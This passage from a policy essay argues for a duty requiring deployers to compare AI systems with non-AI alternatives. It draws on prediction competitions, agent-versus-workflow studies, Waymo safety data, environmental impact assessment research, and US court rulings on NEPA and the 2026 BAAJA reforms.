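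The $200 is also a guess, and it may leave out the customer's losses. Suppose it covers only the insurer's cost of correcting an error, and the affected family loses another $1,800, for a total of $2,000 per error. AI advice then costs $5.5 million a year and the agent $4.1 million, so the agent's cost advantage grows. But if the $20 million mass failure consists of 100,000 wrong decisions at $200 each, its cost grows tenfold, to $200 million, and the break-even probability drops from 2.5% to 0.7%. An insurer that ignored its customers' losses would therefore accept a probability of mass failure more than three times too high.

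### Predicting what will happen to people

Public bodies sometimes buy AI to predict events in people's lives, such as eviction. Simple methods have been hard to beat at this. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition held in 2017. The 160 teams received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, mostly from a child's first nine years, and had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and eviction.

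Guessing the average for everyone would score 0, and perfect predictions would score 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a model with four variables chosen by an expert. Salganik and colleagues advised policymakers to check whether a complex model is more accurate than simple models or human experts, and whether any gain is worth the extra cost.

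A newer study of the same families tested whether those six outcomes were unusual. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 outcomes, then compared the best one with a model that used just one variable. They call the difference "skill", a term from weather forecasting, where a complex model has to do better than assuming that tomorrow will be like today. The median skill was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the one-variable model did better than the complex one.

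A simple model predicted a teenager's height as well as the complex models did once the researchers added the child's height at age nine. Both scored 0.62. With only the child's sex, the simple model had scored 0.33, so height was one of a few outcomes for which the complex models seemed to do much better. A vendor can likewise exaggerate its product's advantage by testing it against a poor alternative.

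Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning, and newer methods might do better. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) included some of these in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Entries were scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of births a model found with the share of its predicted births that happened. With survey data, the best model scored 0.76. A model based on basic facts such as age and partnership scored 0.25, but one that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64, which most entries failed to beat. With government records on the whole population, the best score was 0.59, and a large language model trained on people's life histories scored 0.57.

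Asking people is therefore an option worth testing. Before buying software that uses records to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent, the county could ask tenants whether they expect to.

A second AI system is a useful check on the first only if it makes different mistakes, and the deployer should test that before relying on it. These competitions show that different models can make similar mistakes. The five best models based on Dutch government records all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the entries' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

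All of this counts against tools that rank people by what they may do years from now, but it has little bearing on systems that extract information already on the page, such as the total on a receipt.

### Agents and fixed workflows

When a task supplies the information needed to answer it, the closest alternative to an agent is often a fixed workflow, which may call an AI model for some of its steps. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning, using the same AI model and tools for both. The workflows averaged 64% correct and cost $0.70 per 100 cases, while the agents averaged 56% and cost $1.66. Workflows did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. On a task that required applying tax rules, the workflow got 50% right and the agent 15%.

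The comparison slightly favoured the workflows, because the researchers had spent about six weeks building and tuning them, while the agents ran on a default set of instructions. A deployer could rig a comparison in either direction by tuning the option it prefers and neglecting the other.

Kumar and colleagues also had AI write the workflows. On eight of the tasks, the best of these methods averaged 76%, compared with 55% for the workflows that people had written. For trip planning, the AI produced ordinary code that solved every evaluation case without calling an AI model. Few deployers will think to list this option. The insurer could use AI once to write fixed rules for small claims, then have people check the rules before running them. Checking could be hard, since some of the study's programs were hundreds of steps long.

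Stronger models can reverse the result of a comparison. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 simulated tasks that required following directions through a building. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two fixed workflows succeeded in 49% and 54% of the tasks, and an agent that chose its own steps succeeded in 46%. With Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5.1, the agent succeeded in 83% and both workflows in 62%. The one person who tried the tasks succeeded in 94%. Costs also change quickly. The agent's median cost per task fell from $0.70 to $0.14 between two successive versions of Claude Opus, another Anthropic model.

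Other tests had similar results. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), which covers machine-learning engineering, the leading models gained from working alone for a long session, while a smaller model ranked higher when it made many separate attempts. In *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (2025), 95.3% of programs reached a simulation with an agent, compared with 72.1% with a fixed sequence designed by experts. Reaching a simulation is only an intermediate step, though, and a program that runs can still be wrong.

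The clinic study and Kumar and colleagues' tests both used models that are fairly weak by late 2026 standards, so their results may not hold for an agent bought today. Rejecting an agent because of last year's figures could be as big a mistake as trusting a vendor's promise.

### Where AI beat existing practice

Driverless cars have the best long-run record. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and methods from peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes the data.

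Much of the work went into making the human figures comparable with Waymo's. Waymo has to report almost any contact that causes damage, while police don't hear about an estimated 32% of human crashes that cause injuries. The company adjusts the human injury rate for this but not the rate of serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer on that measure than they are. It also leaves motorways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, and neither set of figures includes much driving in snow.

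The comparison is with the average driver, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. An alternatives duty would require a comparison with other ways to provide the same ride, and the closest is a sober professional driver in a new car. Waymo acknowledges that such comparisons would be useful but says that nobody publishes the mileage data needed to make them for taxi drivers or sober drivers. Still, the gap between Waymo and the average driver is so large that the choice of alternative may not matter. To match Waymo's injury rate, professional drivers would have to be involved in less than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. The crash rate does not measure the likelihood that a faulty update could affect every car at once.

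Hurricane forecasting methods are easier to compare fairly because they all forecast the same storms, and forecasters soon learn which was right. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted storm tracks more accurately than any of its main rivals, according to the Florida television station Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center's official forecast came second. Forecasters measure all of them against a "no-skill" benchmark, which combines the historical average with the assumption that a storm will keep doing what it is doing. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that by September 2026, DeepMind's model was again ahead of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

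Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company developed the model with the center's forecasters and presents it as a tool for people who issue warnings. In the worked example's terms, this is AI advice. The record shows that the AI's forecasts are better than the old ones, but not that the model should be allowed to order an evacuation.

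### Does the duty favour the status quo?

Critics can fairly complain that an alternatives duty protects whatever is already in place. Nobody made the insurer prove that hiring staff was its best option, but it would have to prove this about an AI system. That protection could do harm when the new system is safer. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. A law that kept driverless cars off the road until their makers had ruled out every human alternative would have led to more injuries.

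But the deployer has to measure present practice too. A full comparison would give this insurer reason to change, because AI advice beats staff alone by $1.0 million a year, and even the agent beats them unless the chance of a mass failure is above 7.5%. AI's value in hurricane forecasting became clear so quickly because forecasters were already scoring the official forecast.

Most organisations have no such scores. The Brazilian doctor's error rate is unknown, and so are those of most benefits offices. Where records do exist, they tend to miss human errors, as they do with car crashes, while an AI system may log everything it does. A comparison based on recorded errors will then favour the people. The fix is to have experts recheck a random sample of decisions from every option without knowing who or what made them. A rule could read:

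> A deployer shall measure the errors of every option it compares, including the AI system and its present practice, by the same method and on the same kinds of cases.

The comparison should also count the risk of mass failures by staff, since a mistake in a training manual can lead every handler to refuse the same kind of claim for years. If the insurer assigned both options that rely on staff a 1% yearly chance of a $20 million failure, the expected yearly cost of each would rise by $200,000, and the agent's break-even point against AI advice would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%.

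A duty that makes the deployer prove its case would still favour the status quo somewhat, because new systems have short records. The insurer can build a record sooner by having the agent decide real claims in the background while staff make the decisions that count. This puts no customer at risk and gives error rates for the agent and the staff on the same claims. It reveals much less about mass failures, because fraudsters have no reason to attack an agent that can't pay them. To address that risk, the insurer would have to hire people to attack the agent, then start it on small payments with a low daily limit.

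## Telling a real analysis from one done for show

A deployer can list eight options with the cost of each when it has already chosen the AI system. This is perfunctory compliance, which means producing the required document without letting the comparison affect the decision. The result alone doesn't show whether this has happened, because an honest comparison often favours the original plan too.

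Environmental assessments are the best place to study the problem, since agencies have been writing them for more than fifty years. But governments have mostly measured how long the documents are and how long they take to write.

### What the official figures measure

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) covers 656 final statements. Their median length was 447 pages and their average was 661, and appendices added another 1,042 pages on average. Four statements for a national emergency radio network averaged 5,654 pages each. The council's regulations at the time set a normal limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. Only 7% of the statements met the lower limit. Even without summaries and similar material, only 19% met it in 2018. The council mentions the number of alternatives as a possible cause of length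 but didn't count the alternatives.

Statements on energy projects have become shorter since Congress added page limits to the statute in 2023. Zapatka and Landau found that the median fell from 260 pages to 212, although 35% of the newer statements still exceed 300. They count 500 words as a page, so their figures aren't comparable with the council's. They didn't test whether the shorter documents are better or worse, or whether agencies moved material into appendices, which the limits don't cover.

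Reviews have also become faster. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) reports that the median time from the public notice that opens a review to the final statement fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. These figures include any months when work stopped. Nobody has government-wide figures for the shorter types of review.

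A review that takes years or runs to many pages doesn't show that an agency took its alternatives seriously. The Gross Dam permit took 14 years, and the last five options were all enlargements of the same dam. The Council on Environmental Quality now reports to Congress every year on missed deadlines, according to its *CEQ Publications and Reports* page. But there seems to be no official count of how many options agencies compare, how often they choose no action, or how often the comparison changes a project.

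### What researchers found in the documents

*Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment* (Steinemann, 2001) studied US assessments and traced their weak comparisons to a late start. An agency typically began the assessment after it had proposed a project and become attached to it. By then it might have informally dropped less harmful options, and the public's comments came too late to influence the list of alternatives. The earlier choice that led to the project, such as building a road instead of improving a railway, may never have been assessed.

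Some official guidance treats this as normal. *Alternatives*, a guidance sheet from Rural Development, part of the US Department of Agriculture, acknowledges that sites are "often predetermined before the Agency becomes involved". It then asks for a record of why the site was chosen, for example because the owner already had the land. That record truthfully explains the owner's choice, but it doesn't show whether another site would have been better.

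The most detailed European study is *Die Alternativenprüfung in der Strategischen Umweltprüfung und der Umweltverträglichkeitsprüfung*, written for Germany's Federal Environment Agency. Peters, Weingarten and colleagues (2020) read the environmental assessment documents for 20 plans and programmes and 12 individual projects, then checked their conclusions with practitioners. The options in the plans often differed only slightly, and some plans included "alibi alternatives" that seemed unable to meet the plan's goals. Most of the reports described and assessed several options but left out the final comparison between them.

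In the project files, the comparison of alternatives mostly served to present the proposal as the best choice. Applicants had usually screened the options before they applied, and only one of the 12 files documented that screening in detail. Under some German permit laws, the authority decides only whether the project is lawful as proposed. In those cases, most applicants and authorities saw no need to compare alternatives. An AI licensing law would have the same problem if it required only that a system meet a safety standard.

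Peters and colleagues acknowledge that 12 projects are too few for statistical analysis. They also had to rely on the authorities' written records, so they may have missed comparisons that nobody wrote down.

European governments assess new laws and policies as well as projects, and researchers have found similar problems in those assessments. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviews the research. In one study it covers, Dunlop and colleagues classified how officials had used 31 assessments from the EU and the UK, allowing more than one use for each. Officials used 13 of them to understand the problem better and used 16 perfunctorily. Radaelli examined British assessments from 2005 to 2007 and got the impression that most had started after officials had chosen an option. Swedish officials carried out almost 10,000 assessments in five years, and the great majority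 were a few sentences long.

The Scottish review warns that critical studies are easier to write than favourable ones and that academics are especially prone to writing them. Much of this research is also old. The studies show that perfunctory compliance is common, but their samples are too small and varied to give a rate applicable to AI.

How often a state considers alternatives also depends on which projects its law covers. According to *No Alternative*, a law review note on Minnesota's environmental statute, Minnesota considers alternatives less often than similar states do. The note proposes a rule change so that the state compares alternatives for more projects.

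### Evidence that the duty changed projects

Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) provide the best count of actual changes in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, which examined 108 federal impact statements. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 and credited public comments in 69 of those. They changed their plans for reducing harm in 45. In 21 of 104 statements, the agency switched to a new preferred option and credited the public each time.

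One in five is a substantial share, given how attached agencies are to their proposals. But the study relies on the agencies' own explanations, and agencies that must answer comments in their final statements have a reason to show that they listened. The counts also don't distinguish between moving a road by fifty metres and choosing a different road. And comments can improve a project even if the agency compared the alternatives poorly, though people can comment usefully on alternatives only if the agency publishes some.

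These figures also leave out changes that an agency or company made before anyone outside saw the plan. Peters and colleagues found that applicants usually looked at less harmful designs before applying, because they knew an assessment was coming. For about half of the 20 plans, officials or members of the public suggested alternatives while the plan was still a rough draft. Applicants quietly discard good options at this undocumented early stage, but much of the duty's benefit probably comes from it too.

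To see what happens at that stage, a researcher has to follow a project from the beginning. Randolph and Ortolano (1976) did this in *NEPA and the Consideration of Alternatives*, which covers more than five years of the Army Corps of Engineers' water planning on the Carmel River in California. They got information from Corps staff, county officials, the local water company and an environmental group. This method can show how an early idea changed, but it's slow, and one river can't represent thousands of projects. No one seems to have done it on a large scale.

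Reviews of the evidence differ mainly in tone. Mandelker (2010), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, reports that most studies found a "moderately positive effect". He considers Serge Taylor's 1984 book on the Corps and the Forest Service the most careful of them. Taylor concluded that the act worked best where an agency's environmental analysts were independent and influential, and where pressure came from both inside and outside the agency. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995), in *Environmental Impact Assessment*, judged that assessments around the world had had far less influence than their early supporters hoped. Both views can be right, since those supporters expected a great deal.

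An AI law could make the early changes much easier to measure by requiring the deployer to keep its first dated project plan and file it with the comparison. If the county first planned an agent that could refuse applications, and the final version can only approve them, a reviewer would see the change and could ask what caused it.

### Why agencies go through the motions

The clearest cause of an analysis done for show is an earlier commitment, as in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000). The Makah, a Washington State tribe with a treaty right to hunt whales, wanted to resume hunting after a gap of about seventy years. In March 1996, federal officials signed an agreement to help the tribe seek an international quota of up to five grey whales a year. They circulated a draft environmental assessment only in August 1997, after opponents complained. In October they signed a new agreement, and four days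 later they published the final assessment, which found no significant impact.

A federal appeals court ruled that the assessment had come too late, because the government had already committed itself to the hunt. Two of the three judges thought it highly likely that this commitment had slanted the analysis, and they ordered a new assessment free of its influence. The same agency wrote the new assessment and in 2001 again supported a hunt. The hunt may well have been justified, but an assessment written after the government has committed itself is poor evidence of that.

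A deployer can commit itself without signing a contract. The county may accept a free trial, connect the agent to its payment system, let two clerks leave and tell the local newspaper that waiting times will fall. Choosing the clerks after that would mean reversing itself publicly and hiring again. A deployer should therefore make the comparison before taking the first of these steps. For the county, two pages written before the first call to a vendor would be more useful than two hundred written after the trial. Randolph and Ortolano quote the council's 1974 advice to make a rough analysis at the start of planning and refine it as alternatives emerge. The World Bank's *Analysis of Alternatives in Environmental Assessment* (1996) likewise called for the comparison to influence decisions when planners first identify a project, or earlier.

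Another cause is that proposers often write their own assessments. In the EU the applicant describes the alternatives, and since 2023 US law has let a project's sponsor prepare the environmental document under the agency's supervision. This makes some sense because the applicant knows the project best. But Peters and colleagues found that records tended to be worse when one office, or even one person, handled every step, and they recommend separating the people who compare the options from those who review the comparison. An AI vendor is likely to offer a ready-made template for the assessment. The vendor can describe its product in detail but has no reason to find out whether a shorter form would clear the backlog.

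The proposer also risks little by writing a poor comparison. The National Environmental Policy Act imposes no fines, so the main threat is a lawsuit, and opponents take only a small fraction of reviews to court. An agency will usually get its project even if its analysis is weak, and an official who writes a strong one may embarrass a superior. The Scottish review describes a related problem in which governments tell officials that assessments will bring large benefits, but expect no real change in practice and no extra cost. If the county board has already counted the savings from automation in its budget, the staff who write the comparison will know that the board wants it to favor automation.

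### Signs a reviewer can check

A comparison can be genuine even if it doesn't change the decision. A European study of 54 health assessments of policies, also covered in the Scottish review, looked at whether the decision changed and whether the decision-makers acknowledged the findings. It counted an assessment as partly effective if the decision-makers gave reasons for not following it, and classed a change as "opportunistic" if they would have made it anyway. A reviewer therefore has to look at how the deployer reached its decision, and much of that is in ordinary office records.

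| Warning sign | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison is later than the commitment | Dates of the contract, the trial and the first access to live data | The deployer could cancel free of charge |
| Only the AI system has detailed costs | The number of cost items for each option, and who supplied them | The other options failed a basic requirement |
| The reasons would fit any project | Whether they still make sense with another office's name in them | Standard text, with local evidence elsewhere |
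| Options disappeared early | The first project plan and notes of early meetings | Someone found a fatal flaw and recorded it |
| The system does far more than the need requires | Its capacity and permissions against the purpose statement | It serves a second need that the deployer has documented |
| No result could have changed the decision | A pass mark that the deployer wrote down before testing | The law left only one lawful option |

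A reviewer can quickly spot a generic reason, such as "Additional staff would be less scalable and less consistent," because it could appear in any office's file. A reason like "We advertised four clerks' jobs in March and again in May, and had one qualified applicant" is specific to this county, and the reviewer can check it by looking up the advertisements.

A reviewer can check a proposal against the need, as the Carmel River plans show. Local planners expected the area to use about 23,500 acre-feet of water a year by 2000, and its existing sources could safely supply about 22,200. The dam the Corps proposed would have raised the supply to 58,200, more than twice the expected use. The local water company was considering a smaller dam that would have raised it to 34,200. The Corps also wanted to control floods, and experts disagreed about the existing supply, so the mismatch doesn't prove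 bad faith. But a reviewer should ask what the extra capacity was for, and should ask the same about the extra permissions of an AI agent that needs to read rent applications but can change every county record.

The last sign in the table is the most telling, and a reviewer can test it with one question. What error rate would have made the director hire clerks instead? If the director can't name one, the comparison probably had no chance of affecting the choice. If the director names one only after seeing the results, it will be a figure that the agent happens to beat. A rule could require the answer in advance:

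> Before testing any option, a deployer shall file its first project plan and state which results would lead it to choose a non-AI alternative.

The director could still set an easy pass mark, such as any error rate below 20%. But the mark would be on file, and a reviewer could compare it with the staff's current error rate.

A regulator with many files can also detect a pattern that no single file would show. Suppose an honest comparison would favour a non-AI alternative only one time in ten. The chance that 50 independent comparisons would all favour AI is then:

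0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

If all 50 files recommend AI, some of the comparisons were probably for show, or honest comparisons favour AI more often than the regulator assumed. It is also possible that offices that decided against AI never filed anything. The law should therefore require deployers to file the comparison even when they reject AI. Otherwise the regulator's statistics will leave out cases where the duty worked, as the environmental statistics do.

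### When AI writes the comparison

*Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren 2025) reports that federal agencies have begun piloting AI to prepare environmental impact statements. Deployers will surely use AI to write their comparisons too. The county could have a model write 300 pages on eight options in one afternoon.

A long analysis used to show that somebody had paid for months of work, though length was never good evidence of a real comparison. Polish was a slightly better sign, because specific and well-organised writing usually came from someone who had studied the subject. Both now cost almost nothing to produce. A model also tends to give generic reasons when nobody has given it local facts. Copying was already a problem with Canada's AI questionnaire, and software that rewords each answer will make it harder to spot.

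Invented detail is a more serious risk. A model's draft may include a recruitment drive that never happened, and a busy director may sign it without noticing. A reviewer can guard against this by checking a random sample of factual claims against outside records. If 10% of the claims in a long document are false, checking 20 of them gives about an 88% chance of finding at least one false claim.

Banning AI drafts would be a mistake, though, because a small office that could never afford to study eight options can now get a decent first draft on each, and the model may suggest one that nobody there had considered. Saren proposes AI systems that outsiders can audit, with people overseeing the critical stages. For comparisons of AI systems, the most useful safeguard would be to require the deployer to keep the instructions it gave the model. "Compare these eight options" and "write a comparison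 that supports buying the agent" can produce documents that look equally thorough, but a record of the second instruction would prove that the analysis was done for show. The deployer should also disclose whether the model that wrote the comparison comes from a company that would profit from the purchase.

AI can help outside reviewers at least as much. The dataset that Zapatka and Landau used contains more than 120,000 machine-readable environmental documents from about 60,000 reviews. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built it for a project to speed up permits, but it is public, so critics can use it too. With a model, a campaign group with a few volunteers could do work that until recently would have taken a large staff, such as searching for identical reasons in unrelated projects, finding options that are in a draft but not the final version, or listing the public comments that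 an agency never answered.

Inconsistent and incomplete records make it harder to tell a real analysis from one done for show. Agencies use different headings for the same subject, so the effect on a view may appear under "Visual Resources", "Aesthetics" or "Scenic Resources". Many documents lack clear dates, which reviewers need most. The laboratory's software labels documents with at least 90% accuracy, which is good enough to find suspicious cases but not to accuse anyone, so a person should read the original before making a complaint. An AI law could avoid many of these problems by requiring deployers to file their comparisons in a public register with fixed headings, including the date of the first commitment and the cost and error rate of every option.

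Deployers can run reviewers' checks on their own analyses before they file. A county that knows reviewers search for generic reasons will have its model add specific ones, and a vendor could sell that as a service. The signs that stay reliable will be those based on records the deployer can't rewrite, such as the vendor's invoice, the published job advertisement, and the results of an outsider's recheck of a random sample of decisions.

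## What courts do with a bad analysis

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not expressly give anyone the right to sue. Early impact statements were typically under ten pages long, according to histories that Dobkin cites, and agencies could treat them as a formality. That changed with *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a case about a nuclear power station on Chesapeake Bay. The Atomic Energy Commission's rules required an environmental report with each licence application, but the board deciding the application could ignore the report unless someone objected. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected those rules. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the act "creates judicially enforceable duties", which a report the board could ignore did not fulfil.

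Opponents bring these cases under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute that lets people harmed by a federal agency ask a court to set aside decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious". The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, changed the rules for these cases (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The table follows a challenge from start to finish, using Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) and a critical memo, Bookbinder's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026).

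| Stage | Before BAAJA | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone the decision injures, on any issue that anyone raised in comments | Only people who raised the issue themselves and allege "direct harm" |
| Deadline | Up to six years | 150 days |
| First court | Usually a district court | An appeals court |
| Halt during the case | Possible | Not for a NEPA violation alone |
| Final remedy | Cancel the approval, stop work or send the review back | Send the review back while the approval stands |

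### How often opponents sue and win

Opponents challenged about 0.22% of the NEPA decisions that agencies made between 2001 and 2013. They challenge full impact statements far more often. Dobkin cites estimates of 30.8% for the Forest Service and 1.9% for the Department of Energy.

Agencies usually win NEPA cases on appeal. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) reports that judges upheld the agency's review in about 80% of the roughly 387 cases that reached the federal appeals courts from 2013 through 2022. In 2024, agencies won 81% of 26 appeal decisions. Twenty of those decisions came from two courts, the D.C. Circuit and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states.

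These counts cover whole cases, so they don't show how often a claim about alternatives succeeds. Judging by the rulings on purpose statements, a challenger probably does better by pointing to a question the agency never asked than by asking a judge to prefer a different answer. Opponents won in *Simmons* because the Army Corps had never asked whether two communities needed a single water source. They lost in the Burlington airport case, where they wanted the judges to reject the applicant's choice of city.

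### Who could sue over an AI system

Federal courts hear only people with standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The Supreme Court relaxed this a little for procedural duties in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), saying that someone living beside the site of a proposed dam could sue over a missing impact statement without proving that the statement would have stopped the dam. Someone whose rent application is about to be decided by an AI agent is in much the same position, and shouldn't have to prove that a proper analysis would have led the county to hire clerks instead.

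Other people affected by AI would find it harder to establish standing to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages over the label, because the agency had sent only their reports to other businesses. If an AI tool wrongly scores a tenant as a bad risk, the tenant might likewise be unable to sue until a landlord uses the score. A tenants' charity can't gain standing by spending its own money on a campaign, since the court rejected that basis in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). It would need a member whom the tool had harmed or was about to harm.

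Standing is hardest to establish when the worst outcome is a rare disaster. Nobody can show an injury from a purchasing agent that might one day corrupt the records of a dozen organisations, and a comparison with non-AI alternatives comes too late once the disaster has happened. BAAJA's "direct harm" test would make this worse. Bookbinder points out that the term is new and undefined, so judges could use it to narrow standing further. An AI law should let a regulator or attorney general sue without showing any injury. A state could also let more people sue in its own courts, which don't have to follow the federal rules on standing.

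The requirement to have commented would be especially bad to copy. People who lose their jobs next year can't comment on the county's purchase this year, because they don't yet know they will need help with the rent.

### The deadline and the record

The 150-day deadline is less of a problem. Even Bookbinder, who opposes the law, thinks it gives people who took part in a review more than enough time to decide whether to sue. For AI, the start date is the important detail. A group that commented on the county's plan could reasonably have a few weeks from publication to sue. But a tenant may first hear of the agent when it refuses their application two years later, so the tenant's deadline should start with the refusal.

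BAAJA also sends cases straight to the appeals courts. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, written by senators' staff on the two committees behind the bill, most cases will go to the court for the region where the project is, and cases about projects with no physical location will go to the court in Washington. Copying this rule for software would therefore send nearly every case to Washington. Skipping the district court should save time, but Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that lawyers don't expect it to guarantee faster results.

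Judges normally decide a case on the material the agency had when it made its decision. That protects agencies from arguments invented later, and it stops them from inventing reasons afterwards, as the Overton Park officials tried to do. BAAJA moves the cut-off much earlier. As Bookbinder (2026) explains in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, an agency no longer has to consider research that becomes public after it announces the review. This might exclude a few fish studies from the review of a dam, but it could exclude most of the relevant evidence about AI. If the county announced its review in January and researchers showed in March that the agent misreads handwritten payslips, the county could ignore the finding and buy the agent in June. A cut-off two weeks before the decision would still give officials a fixed body of evidence, but they would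 have to consider findings like this one.

An AI record may also be secret. Members of the public can request most of a county's documents, but vendors often treat test results as trade secrets, and a private insurer normally has no duty to publish its analysis. The law could require every contract for a covered system to let the deployer publish the system's error rates, and a judge could read anything truly confidential in private. The deployer should also record which version of the system it tested and with what settings. The developer may have withdrawn that version by the time a judge reads the file, in which case nobody will be able to repeat the test.

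### Seven County and the new deference

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court told judges how closely to read an impact statement. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network and on to refineries on the Gulf Coast. Trucks were carrying the oil, which limited how much producers could ship. The federal Surface Transportation Board wrote a 3,650-page statement, including appendices, and approved the line. For most wildlife, it had studied the effects of additional drilling only within 500 feet of the track. The appeals court in Washington cancelled the approval in 2023 because it found that the board hadn't properly examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

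The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without a dissent. It held that the board didn't have to study the effects of separate projects, such as wells and refineries, over which it had no authority. It also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of a statement, and to accept any choice within a "broad zone of reasonableness". This deference covers feasible alternatives as well as environmental effects, so an agency now has more freedom to decide how many options to study and how thoroughly. The justices added that a flawed statement is grounds for canceling an approval only if there is some reason to think a better statement might have led the agency to refuse the project.

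The ruling on separate projects would greatly weaken an AI law. If the agent wrongly refuses an application for rent assistance, a landlord may then decide to evict the tenant, and a court may order the eviction. The county could argue that it controls neither the landlord nor the court and so doesn't have to count the eviction, even though the benefit exists to prevent evictions. The law should therefore list the later harms that a comparison has to include.

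Judges also have fewer rules to hold agencies to. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations replaced about 70 sets of agency rules, and courts relied on them for more than four decades. Their withdrawal took effect in April 2025, so judges now have to work from the statute and each agency's own procedures. Legal Planet's *Did anyone in Congress read this law before it was passed* (2024) found that the 2023 amendment had left the statute with three slightly different provisions on alternatives.

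The regulations' legal authority was already in doubt before the White House withdrew them. In *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2024), two of the three judges said that the council had never had the power to issue binding rules. The case was about sightseeing flights over four national parks in California, and the challengers won because the agencies had used existing flights as their baseline, although nobody had ever reviewed the effects of those flights. An AI deployer could easily do the same. If the county runs an agent for a year as a "pilot" and then treats the pilot as present practice, keeping the agent will appear to change nothing.

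Challengers can still win on alternatives. Two weeks after *Seven County*, the Ninth Circuit held that the Bureau of Land Management had acted arbitrarily in approving Willow, a large oil project in the Alaskan Arctic. The Bureau had screened out some options because they wouldn't allow full development of the oil field, then approved a scaled-down version without explaining whether it met the same standard. In September 2026, by contrast, the Tenth Circuit accepted the Army Corps's combined purpose for Gross Dam.

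Two rulings are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that judges will penalise inconsistency even when they defer on the purpose of a project. A reviewer of an AI comparison can look for the same fault by checking whether the deployer's reason for rejecting a non-AI alternative also applies to the AI system. If the county rejected fixed-rule software because it can't decide every application, and then bought an agent that passes 30% of them to staff, the county would need to explain why the same limitation didn't rule out the agent.

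### What a court can order

The Willow judges left the project's approval in place while the bureau wrote a better explanation. Courts had been doing this more often even before BAAJA. Under a test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a judge considers how serious the error is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. Bookbinder adds that judges had grown reluctant to cancel permits over a poor review because the agency usually reaches the same result the second time.

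BAAJA turns this tendency into a rule. If a review violates NEPA, the court can only send it back to the agency, and the project can go ahead in the meantime. BAAJA also limits agencies' ability to change or revoke permits they have issued. Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that the new analysis therefore can't lead to a different permit. Sankar works for Earthjustice, which brings many of these cases.

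The law firm Arnold & Porter is less pessimistic in a memo published with C2ES Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). C2ES Action supported the bill and paid for the memo. The lawyers note that the limits on changing permits exempt action taken under any applicable law or regulation, and they conclude that, with some exceptions, courts keep their powers under the other statutes that govern a project. If so, a duty to choose the less harmful option has become much more valuable than a duty to describe it, because a judge may still be able to cancel a permit that breaks a substantive rule. The wetlands test may be one of the exceptions, however. The Institute for Progress's *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a supporter's guide, lists limits on judicial review among the changes to the Clean Water Act.

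The penalties now favour speed over quality. Under the bill as introduced, if an agency missed a deadline, the senior career staff responsible for the review had to spend at least half their working week fixing the problem, and the agency head couldn't travel more than 25 miles on official business until the review was out. An agency that publishes a poor comparison on time risks only having to do more work later. Bookbinder expects agencies to put in as little effort as possible, which seems likely.

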